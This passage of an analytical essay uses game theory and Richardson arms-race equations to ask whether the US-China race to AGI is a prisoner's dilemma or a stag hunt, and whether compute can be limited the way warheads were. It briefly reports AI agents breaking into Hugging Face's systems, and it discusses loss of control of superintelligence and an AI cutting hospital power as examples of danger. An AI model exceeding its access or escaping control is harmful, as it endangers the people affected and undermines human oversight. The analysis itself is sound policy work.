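Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to race. Inspections that lowered that estimate from 60 to 40 percent would lead it to hold back, even without a penalty for cheating. The surprise-attack game has the same structure.

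In a preemption game, the first side to move takes the prize. Economists use "preemption" to mean moving before a competitor, not attacking one. Suppose the prize is worth 10, rushing costs 1, and each side has an even chance of winning the prize if both make the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival moves now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wait** | 5 | 0 |
| **Move now** | 9 | 4 |

When both sides could finish building AGI immediately, racing is a prisoner's dilemma. But if inspectors could show that a state's rival was two years from finishing, the state could wait a year, avoid the downsides of rushing and still get there first. Such reassurance can therefore slow the race early on, but it does little once both sides are close.

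We can't tell which game states and companies are in just from the fact that they are hurrying. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in their own selfish interest. People can race when there is no prize worth racing for, just as chess champions can play aggressively against each other outside a tournament.

### What does a country gain by accelerating?

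The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, but disaster is more likely if the winner took less. Having more teams, or more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely. More information about each other's abilities can also do this, because a team that knows its rivals are close can see that it has to cut safety to beat them.

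*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models why a country would choose to accelerate. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If only one accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

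Accelerating while the rival doesn't raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is worth more than the cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Who accelerates | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country | 60 | 60 |
| This country only | 66 | 46 |
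| The rival only | 34 | 14 |
| Both countries | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, a country accelerates whatever its rival does. When *c* is 30, it prefers to keep the baseline pace if its rival does, so the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 1 − 16/*c*, which is about 47 percent when *c* is 30 and 90 percent when *c* is 160.

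In both columns, the best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate, because the disaster cost is the same whether one country or both cut corners. If the second country to cut corners added another 30 to that cost, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 14 by holding back and 0 by accelerating, so it should hold back. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed disaster cost among the assumptions that future work could change. Changing it would be reasonable if each hurried project could cause its own disaster, but not if only the first AGI matters.

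The model also assumes that both countries have the same beliefs. If Washington instead puts *c* at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does, and Beijing then does better by accelerating too. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore isn't enough to prevent a race.

China's government may not have the same goal, either. CNAS reported in August 2026 that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A country that sees little difference between *A* and *B* gains little by matching an American sprint, and may not find it worth the money.

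### Can repeated play make restraint pay?

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Both countries start at the baseline pace. If either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Game theorists call this strategy a "grim trigger".

In the prisoner's dilemma above, where *c* is 10, and ignoring any profits along the way, a country that cheats gains 16 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Once the rival reacts, the two race on equal terms. But cheating also brings on the cost of 10, which both countries would otherwise have avoided. If *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in the round when a country cheats, the country should keep its promise as long as 16*h* < 10, or *h* is below 62.5 percent. So two countries that would certainly race in a single round can restrain each other over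 many rounds.

A round is best thought of as the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes a year and AGI is probably many years away, *h* is small and restraint looks feasible. If AI research might speed up so much that AGI arrived before anyone noticed the cheating, *h* would be close to 1 and the promise would fail. Better monitoring lowers *h* by shortening the round.

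Profits can undo this. Suppose *h* is 10 percent, and one unanswered round of acceleration also brings 10 in extra revenue and military capability if AGI doesn't arrive. The expected gain from cheating then rises from 1.6 to 10.6, which is more than the loss. Advanced AI earns its developers a lot of money long before anyone has AGI, so this may be the most serious practical weakness of the argument for repeated play.

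Root reaches a gloomier conclusion from a sequence of games between the United States and China. In his one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI breakthroughs might provide), repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition less stable.

Repetition probably makes things worse in his analysis because he also allows for decisive weapons. A threat to retaliate next year does little to deter a rival that may have disarmed you by then. The effects of sabotage can also carry over, since a state that loses a training run in one round starts the next round behind.

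The threat of sabotage could have the opposite effect if states used it only against rivals that race, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want from MAIM. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a state that races alone gets 4. If its rival had a 50% chance of wrecking the project and leaving it with nothing, racing alone would be worth 2, as in the stag hunt. But this works only if a state can expect not to be sabotaged when it holds back. In Root's one-shot game, each side sabotages the other whether or not the other races, so holding back doesn't protect a state.

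In Root's last extension, shared dangers build up over time and could make cooperation possible. In the other RAND model's terms, *c* grows until it exceeds the gain from accelerating.

### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that even a huge *c* would not stop the race. Tan works in finance, where real options theory treats an investment as a right that a firm can use now or later. If the outcome is very uncertain, the firm usually does better to wait and learn more. Even rivals in a patent race may all wait. Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic.

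In Tan's model, the chance π that a deployed AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first country to deploy invests *I*. If the system is safe, that country gets a prize *V* and the other gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system isn't safe, both lose *D*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, π is 0.6 and *S* is zero. The last row of the table is not part of Tan's comparison.

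| Outcome for one country | *D* = 200 | *D* = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It deploys first | −30 | −750 |
| Its rival deploys first | −80 | −800 |
| Advantage of being first | 50 | 50 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Making the disaster ten times as large doesn't change the advantage of being first, because *D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out. A country deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π (about 17), but it breaks even only if *V* is at least 150, or 1,350 with the larger disaster. Tan calls the range between the deployment and break-even thresholds the "suicide region".

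Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a larger *D* makes a first strike less attractive. But in his nuclear case, a state that waits gets zero because peace continues, while in his AGI case, it gets −80 because its rival deploys. He argues that AGI has no equivalent of a second strike, so a state that holds back has no threat that could stop its rival. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a short version of the argument, which also concludes that deterrence won't end the race.

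That reason explains why a state can't force its rival to wait, but it doesn't show that the rival would want to deploy. In the suicide region, deploying first has a negative expected payoff by definition, and if neither side deploys, both get zero. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. If mutual restraint is an option, the game in Tan's suicide region is a stag hunt.

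The size of the disaster then does matter. Suppose each side has an even chance of being first if both rush. With *D* at 200, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below about 55 percent. With *D* at 2,000, it should wait if it thinks that chance is below about 97 percent.

This also weakens Tan's claim about warning shots, by which he means disasters too small to threaten humanity, such as a trading system that crashes the markets or an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance a grid. He argues that a warning shot would raise leaders' estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out in his model, so the race would continue unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. In the stag hunt, however, a higher *D* makes each side more willing to trust the other. A warning shot might also lower leaders' estimate of π, which doesn't cancel out in Tan's model, but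 π would have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.1 to stop the race there.

Tan has a better argument for the view that a warning shot could speed up the race. A government may think its own safety work is better than its rival's. If it puts its own π at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, being first lowers the expected loss by a tenth of *D*. An accident that raises its estimate of *D* from 200 to 2,000 therefore raises this "saviour premium" from 20 to 200, which gives it more reason to hurry. The founders of several AI companies have justified building AI in this way. But when *D* is 2,000 and mutual restraint is possible, the government should still wait unless it is about 86 percent sure that its rival will deploy.

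Tan proposes making the first mover pay for a disaster, sharing the prize, and monitoring progress. With *D* at 200, an extra penalty of 125 for causing a disaster would remove the advantage of being first. Tan also gives a formula for the penalty that would eliminate the whole suicide region, but it gives zero when the winner takes everything, the case that worries him most. This is probably a mistake, because setting his two thresholds equal gives a penalty as large as *D*. It is also hard to see who would collect from a government after a global catastrophe. Tan suggests requiring collateral in advance, but the United States and China would have to agree on who holds it.

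In the example, sharing the prize works if the loser can count on at least 42 percent of it, but the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming much stronger. Monitoring helps while the rival is far from finishing. Near the end, however, a country that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in what it considered self-defense.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin with two premises held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these premises should also expect racing to be extremely dangerous.

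One danger of racing is that a frightened rival would attack the AGI project. Another is losing control of the system, since one that could defeat every other military could also threaten the state that built it. The military advantage would probably be decisive only if progress were very fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. But fast progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. The last danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign states, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

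These dangers make the race a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma". In their table, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if both race. As printed, the table gives 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races and 0 to the rival, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state does. But they write that a state should race if its rival does, so the two payoffs are probably swapped.

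With the payoffs corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 89 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could be enough. They also give an example of how a race could start anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse that choice.

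The argument is more persuasive about the kind of danger than about its size. Someone could accept both premises and still think the chance of losing control is 1 percent. The leaders who decide whether to race may also value the outcomes differently from their countries. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated domestic power as a loss, but the people who would hold that power may not.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing they criticize, objects on different grounds. A government that believed in superintelligence enough to fear it would also see that if it fell months behind, it might never catch up. He thinks this would make any arms-control agreement very unstable. Believing in superintelligence makes winning seem more valuable as well as making disaster seem worse, so it doesn't necessarily make restraint easier.

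### How large must the risk be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that AGI can't be like nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same action. He reasoned that a country can keep a nuclear arsenal in reserve, but if it holds back on AGI, it has nothing to retaliate with when its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe was well above 50 percent.

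The post gives the winner of a safe race a payoff *W* and the loser an equal loss. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides get a much worse payoff, which the post calls "Doom". If neither builds, both get zero. Restraint is then stable when the chance of doom is above

*W* / (*W* + |*Doom*|).

The break-even chance of doom is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, which is roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. The table sets *W*, the value of winning, at 10 and doom at −90. Its last row gives the highest probability of the rival building AGI at which a state should still hold back.

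| Who builds | Chance of doom 5% | Chance of doom 20% | Chance of doom 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | 5 | −10 | −40 |
| The rival only | −14 | −26 | −50 |
| Both sides | −4.5 | −18 | −45 |
| Hold back if the rival's chance of building is below | never | 56% | 89% |

The post concludes that the race resembles the decision to launch a nuclear first strike more than the decision to build nuclear weapons. It gives a first strike the payoffs of the surprise-attack game, in which two states can reach a stable peace if each is confident enough that the other will not attack.

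The hard part is how sure each state must be that its rival will hold back. At an 11 percent risk, just above the threshold, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below about 10 percent. The post is right that an agreement becomes possible in principle at fairly low risks, but it would be fragile at 11 percent and much more robust at 50 percent.

A commenter objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, since the winner could control all the resources of the future. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would cure aging in time to save their own life. But losing might be tolerable if the rival shared many of the loser's values. Only the ratio of *W* to doom affects the threshold, so a larger *W* can offset a greater fear of doom.

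### What nobody can measure

In most of the models, a state should race if it is sure its rival will, unless a second racer adds enough danger of its own. In the models, a large prize and a small shared risk also produce a race that trust can't stop. Tan seems to reach a different conclusion about large risks only because he leaves mutual restraint out of his central comparison. If leaders believed a race to superintelligence had even a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a stag hunt would seem to describe it better than a prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary AI competition, where each new system brings revenue and little immediate danger, looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

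The risk is a matter of judgment. Tan reports that the heads of Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent, that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, and that the median researcher in a large survey said 5 percent. By the forum post's formula, restraint is possible at a 20 percent risk if doom is at least four times as bad as winning is good. At 5 percent, doom has to be at least 19 times as bad.

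Estimates of the prize differ even more. Tan assumes the loser gets almost nothing, Abraham and colleagues assume it can still gain by adopting AGI later, and Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would protect it from domination. Nobody knows how much accelerating improves a country's chance of being first or how large a lead would be decisive. In the RAND example, raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.45 reduces the gain from accelerating from 16 to 4, so a cost of 10 that was too small to prevent a race becomes large enough to make restraint stable.

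Governments can still change some of these inputs without knowing their exact values. The countermeasures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would make coming second less bad, which raises *B* and so reduces the reward for racing. Safety research that both sides trusted could bring their estimates of *c* closer together. But if it showed that AGI was easier to control than they had feared, it would also remove one of their reasons to hold back.

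## Is there a point at which neither side gains by building more?

A nuclear build-up can, in principle, end without a treaty, because further warheads add little to a country's safety once it is sure that it could retaliate. Arms-race stability depends on such a stopping point. If frontier AI has one, the United States and China could each reach it and slow down without trusting the other. If it doesn't, the build-up will continue until one side wins, runs short of money or accepts a limit.

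### Enough missiles

In 1968 the US Defense Department estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry. Twice as many would kill about 39 percent and destroy hardly any more industry. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used figures like these to argue that the United States had enough warheads.

The number of missiles a country needs to be sure of retaliating depends on how many its rival could destroy. In the earlier silo example, each warhead destroyed its target with probability 0.8. Suppose each side wants 20 missiles to survive an attack. Against a rival with *n* single-warhead missiles, it needs 20 + 0.8*n* of its own. Two countries with 50 missiles each would want 60, then 68, but each increase would be smaller than the last, and both would stop at 100. If every missile carried two warheads,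 they would stop at 500, and with three warheads at 2,500. If each side hid 20 missiles in submarines that the other couldn't find, neither would need any in silos.

The superpowers built far past any such point. The American stockpile peaked at roughly 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at roughly 40,000 in the 1980s. One reason is that each side also wanted to be able to destroy the other's missiles, so every new enemy missile was another target. China relied on a few hundred warheads for decades. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. But China has been expanding its arsenal quickly since about 2020, so a country can also decide that its old level was too low.

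There may also be a minimum number of weapons below which further cuts make war more likely. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. In the silo example, if two countries each cut their forces from 100 single-warhead missiles to 20, either one would have only four left after an attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their model, argues that the model's results depend on questionable assumptions about when a country would attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

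"Enough" AI is harder to define than enough nuclear weapons, because people want AI for much more than deterring an attack. For a state that cared only about security, it might mean enough to keep its nuclear forces able to retaliate and to counter a rival's new weapons. Like the number of silos a state needs, that amount would rise as the rival improved. Whether two such states ever stop building depends on how much more AI each one needs when the other advances.

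### Richardson's equations

Lewis Richardson described this kind of reaction with two equations:

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which those levels change. The constant *k* measures how much the rival's arms speed up the first country's build-up, and *a* measures how much the cost of its own arms slows that build-up. The constant *g* covers grievances and ambitions that would make the first country arm even if its rival had nothing. The constants *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for the second country. The build-up settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets *ab* as economic self-restraint and *kl* as mutual fear.

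Suppose *a* and *b* are 0.5, and *k* and *l* are 0.4. The build-up settles because *ab* (0.25) is greater than *kl* (0.16). If *g* and *h* are 10, each country stops when its own level is 20 plus 0.8 times its rival's. This is the same rule as in the silo example, and both countries stop at 100. Halving *g* and *h* would halve that level and raising them would raise it, but the build-up would still end however large the grievances were.

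### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike a missile, an AI system can speed up work on its successor by writing code, running experiments, and earning money to buy more chips. To include this, let *x* and *y* stand for AI capability and add 0.15*x* to the first equation and 0.15*y* to the second. The new terms cancel part of the restraint, so *a* and *b* fall from 0.5 to 0.35. Now *ab* is 0.1225, which is less than 0.16, so the build-up never settles. Each country would stop only when its level reached about 29 plus 1.14 times its rival's, and both countries can't meet that condition at once.

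All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. In the table, both countries start at 50 and time is in years.

| Feedback term | *ab* against *kl* | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 > 0.16 | 82 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.2025 > 0.16 | 109 | 145 | 180 | 200 |
| 0.15 | 0.1225 < 0.16 | 212 | 480 | 1,647 | never |

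A little feedback only raises the level at which the countries stop. Feedback above 0.1 removes the stopping point, though this would be hard to notice at first. After one year, the three cases are at about 55, 57 and 63. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds something similar in a different model of AI research, where progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying, so a government can't tell whether it is self-amplifying just by watching how fast its rival moves.

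In the example, the build-up is endless only with both feedback and rivalry. A country with the 0.15 feedback term but no rival would stop at about 29.

A weaker reaction from just one country can also be enough to stop it. If China reacted only half as strongly to American progress, *l* would be 0.2 and *kl* would be 0.08, below 0.1225 even with the feedback term. The real situation may be close to this. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China isn't obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States.

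Slow reactions can destabilize a build-up that would otherwise settle. In Faria and Martynyuk's version of the model, each country responds to conditions as they were some time ago. With the original numbers, their formula puts the longest tolerable delay at about 1.75 years. Beyond that, each side overcorrects for a gap that has already changed, and the swings get larger. A government that needed a year to notice its rival's progress and another to build a data center would exceed the limit. If both countries reacted twice as fast to what they saw, the limit would be half as long. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. The equations don't support such a strong claim, because they describe only levels of arms, which can swing more and more widely without a war.

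A more basic objection is that such models leave out politics. A critique reproduced in *From the Archive* (2021) argues that many arms-race theorists have focused on how each side's weapons provoke the other's and lost sight of the political roots of the competition. The end of the Cold War supports this objection, since American and Soviet arsenals shrank by thousands of warheads after relations improved, although the weapons had changed little. In Richardson's terms, *k*, *l*, *g* and *h* all fell, and the equations can't explain why.

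### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to measure the feedback. It examines whether AI progress would speed up if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

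The estimate starts from past data, in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort seems to produce about 1 percent more efficiency. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15 percent more efficiency. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that were true of all AI research and the starting benefit was close to zero, productivity would have risen by about 9 percent per point. The benefit would have to be nearly tenfold to reach the threshold.

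Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes their conclusion more likely to hold. But they also think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that a system able to build its own successor is neither here yet nor inevitable.

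So the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself, but this doesn't show that a race would settle. Cunningham and colleagues hold staff and compute fixed, while a race makes both grow. They report that the compute for training AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. More capable AI also brings in more money for chips, a second feedback loop that they describe but whose strength they haven't estimated. In the Richardson example, a feedback term of 0.15 is much too weak to sustain one country's buildup by itself, but it is enough to keep two rivals building.

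Several things could still stop an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will speed up some parts of research much more than others, which may cause "growth spurts" that fade. For example, if training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total only halves. Researchers may also run short of good data or compute for experiments. And people may object to the data centers. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Richardson's *a* would include this kind of restraint, although it has nothing to do with China.

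### How long does a lead last?

Companies currently hold the lead only briefly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 53 points on September 7, 2026. Anthropic ended the tie about two weeks later, on September 22, when it launched Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The index is only one test and leaves out unreleased models, so the order inside the laboratories may be different.

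China's lag seems to be longer. Wildeford and Delaney estimated it at about six months in 2025, and the index still showed a clear gap in September 2026.

AI companies meet only half of the definition of arms-race stability. They can't gain a lasting advantage, but they still feel pressure to build because a company that stopped would fall behind within months. Unlike a country with missiles hidden in submarines, which can ignore its rival's next hundred missiles, an AI company has to respond to a rival's next model because its customers may switch.

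A race is less likely to settle when it has more competitors. Suppose that several companies each have a restraint of 0.5 and react to every rival with a strength of 0.2. Three companies would settle, because each one's total reaction to the other two is 0.4, which is less than its restraint. With a fourth company the total rises to 0.6, which exceeds the restraint, so none of them would stop building.

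Short leads are more reassuring for governments, because a state six months behind can probably still protect its nuclear forces. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress began to accelerate by itself, even a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power. Past leads would then be a poor guide to how long the next one would last.

### Is this an arms race?

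Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in arms by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A state that expands its forces to help its industry or reduce unemployment isn't in an arms race. The United States wasn't in one either when it enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, because it wasn't responding to any particular power.

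By this definition, much AI spending isn't part of an arms race either. Companies compete to sell AI to businesses and consumers, and many of their competitors are American. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is about tripling each year, although investors pay for most of the spending in the hope of later profits. Most of this spending would continue if China abandoned AI, so it belongs mainly in *g* in Richardson's equations. A large *g* raises the final level without making the race unstable, but reassurance between Washington and Beijing would then reduce spending less than one might hope.

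Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, rejects the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending on both sides. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year was normal, while in arms races it exceeded 10 percent and could reach 25. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre gave a figure of roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" that would be won by the armed forces best able to change how they work.

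Scharre is right that military budgets don't show an arms race, but the history he recounts shows why a rival may have good reason to fear progress that never appears in those budgets. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter to 62 percent, mostly because of civilian technology, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. If AGI came from a commercial laboratory, counting military spending would miss it.

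Scharre still sees dangers in the competition, which he calls a security dilemma. He worries mainly that armed forces will automate decisions to keep up with faster rivals, and that they will skip tests. Militaries can skip tests even when they aren't racing a foreign rival. Managers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, were under pressure to keep to their schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

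Huntington's distinction between quantitative and qualitative races is more useful for understanding the AI race than the question of what to call it. States build more of the same weapons in a quantitative race and introduce new ones in a qualitative race. Huntington thought qualitative races were less likely to end in war and tended toward parity. For example, the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to start again on more equal terms.

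The evidence that some races are safer than others is thin. The 1987 reprint of the essay lists 13 races, with an editor's notes on how each ended. Those that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, and those that petered out lasted about 20, which seems to support Huntington's claim that longer races are safer. But four of the five that ended in war were preludes to the Second World War, so they are hardly independent cases. War also cuts a race short, so the races that ended in war would be shorter even if length had no effect on safety.

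The AI race is both quantitative, as developers buy more chips, and qualitative, as they find better training methods. A new method can help rivals catch up just as the *Dreadnought* did, especially if they can copy it from a published model. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had some of this effect. But Huntington's reason for expecting parity assumes that owning the newest weapon gives no special help in inventing the next one, which will become less true as AI systems do more research.

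### Did anyone slow down when a rival paused?

Two leading companies paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, which might have shown how rivals react to restraint. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

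Competitors kept releasing models. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21, three days after OpenAI announced its first pause. Google announced a new flagship model on September 30. Companies prepare releases months ahead, so these can't have been responses to the pauses. We would need to see the companies' training schedules to learn whether anyone sped up or slowed down.

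Statements by executives and politicians have been mixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as insisting that month that the United States was leading China "and all others" and would continue to.

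Even complete schedules might not reveal much about how China would react to an American pause, because these pauses were short and followed accidents. A rival has little reason to change its plans because of a two-week pause, but it would face a much bigger decision if a leading company or a government stopped for a year.

### No level is ever enough, or no single prize

Some analysts think neither country could ever safely stop. If a slightly better system could produce a disarming weapon, or start an acceleration the other side couldn't match, no level of capability would be enough, because safety would depend on being ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a country a few months behind might never catch up implies this.

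In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that the same uncertainty should instead push both sides toward cooperation. Neither side knows what the next systems will do, what the other has secretly built or stolen, or how new weapons would perform in a war, so neither can be confident of winning. He also warns that certainty about the outcome would be dangerous, because a side that knew it was losing might take extreme measures, including nuclear ones.

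Drexler expects the two countries to be able to turn to defense eventually, with AI-driven factories producing so many purely defensive weapons that neither side could usefully attack. That would be a real stopping point because, unlike the silo builders, neither country would need to build more whenever the other did. But he expects mass production of defensive weapons to come last, so the countries would have to get through the most uncertain years first. Secure software, better ways of verifying each other's promises and far greater manufacturing capacity would all come before it.

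Mazarr thinks those years will be calmer than most people fear, because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. In his view, fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Without a single prize, each country has less reason to match everything the other does. In the Richardson example with feedback, lowering *k* and *l* from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces *kl* to 0.09, below the threshold of 0.1225, and the build-up settles at 200. Mazarr could therefore be right even if AI speeds up its own development.

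His view fits present behavior better. Most Chinese experts seem to share it, and he writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. But his view depends on leaders seeing that progress is uneven and being reassured by it. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow skills that are easy to check, such as software, mathematics and improving algorithms. AI research could then speed up sharply while medicine, industry and most weapons changed little. A rival's intelligence agency that saw only the faster research might take it for the start of the acceleration the agency feared most.

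## Can compute and algorithms be counted and limited as warheads were?

Rivals can agree to limit a build-up that would not stop by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces by agreement, with interruptions, from 1972. Their last treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026, and Perry World House notes that no treaty has followed it.

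### Why 1,550 was a workable number

Warheads are separate objects that nobody can copy without plutonium or enriched uranium and a specialized factory. Deployed warheads sit on missiles and bombers, and satellites can photograph the silos, submarine bases and airfields. New START limited the missiles, launchers and bombers as well as the warheads.

The treaty also defined exactly what counted. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which had covers that hid their design. Both sides used a crude rule for heavy bombers, counting each as one warhead however many it could carry.

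A warhead's destructive power hardly changes over time. The W88, one of the warheads on American submarines, had a yield of roughly 455 kilotons both when the treaty took effect and when it expired. A count of warheads therefore meant much the same thing in every year of the treaty.

Both countries kept spare warheads in storage, and analysts commonly thought that each could exceed the limit and roughly double its deployed force by loading them onto missiles. This would have taken months or years, and the other side would probably have noticed. The extra warheads would also have given little advantage against a rival with a survivable force.

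Being easy to count made warheads possible to limit, but it didn't make either government want to keep the limit. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and Perry World House blames the failure to extend it largely on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American doubts about whether 1,550 warheads were enough as China's arsenal grew.

### Four things to count

An AI agreement could try to limit chips, training runs, model weights or algorithms. The table compares each of them with warheads.

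| Feature of warheads | Chips | Training runs | Weights | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate objects | Yes | Partly, since a developer can split a run or continue an old one | No, since copies cost almost nothing | No |
| Visible from outside | In large data centers, but not in storage | Only as power use and heat | No | No |
| Clear counting rule | Possible, by computing power | Possible, by total calculations | None | None |
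| Fixed effect per unit | No | No | Yes for a given file, but only tests reveal it | No |
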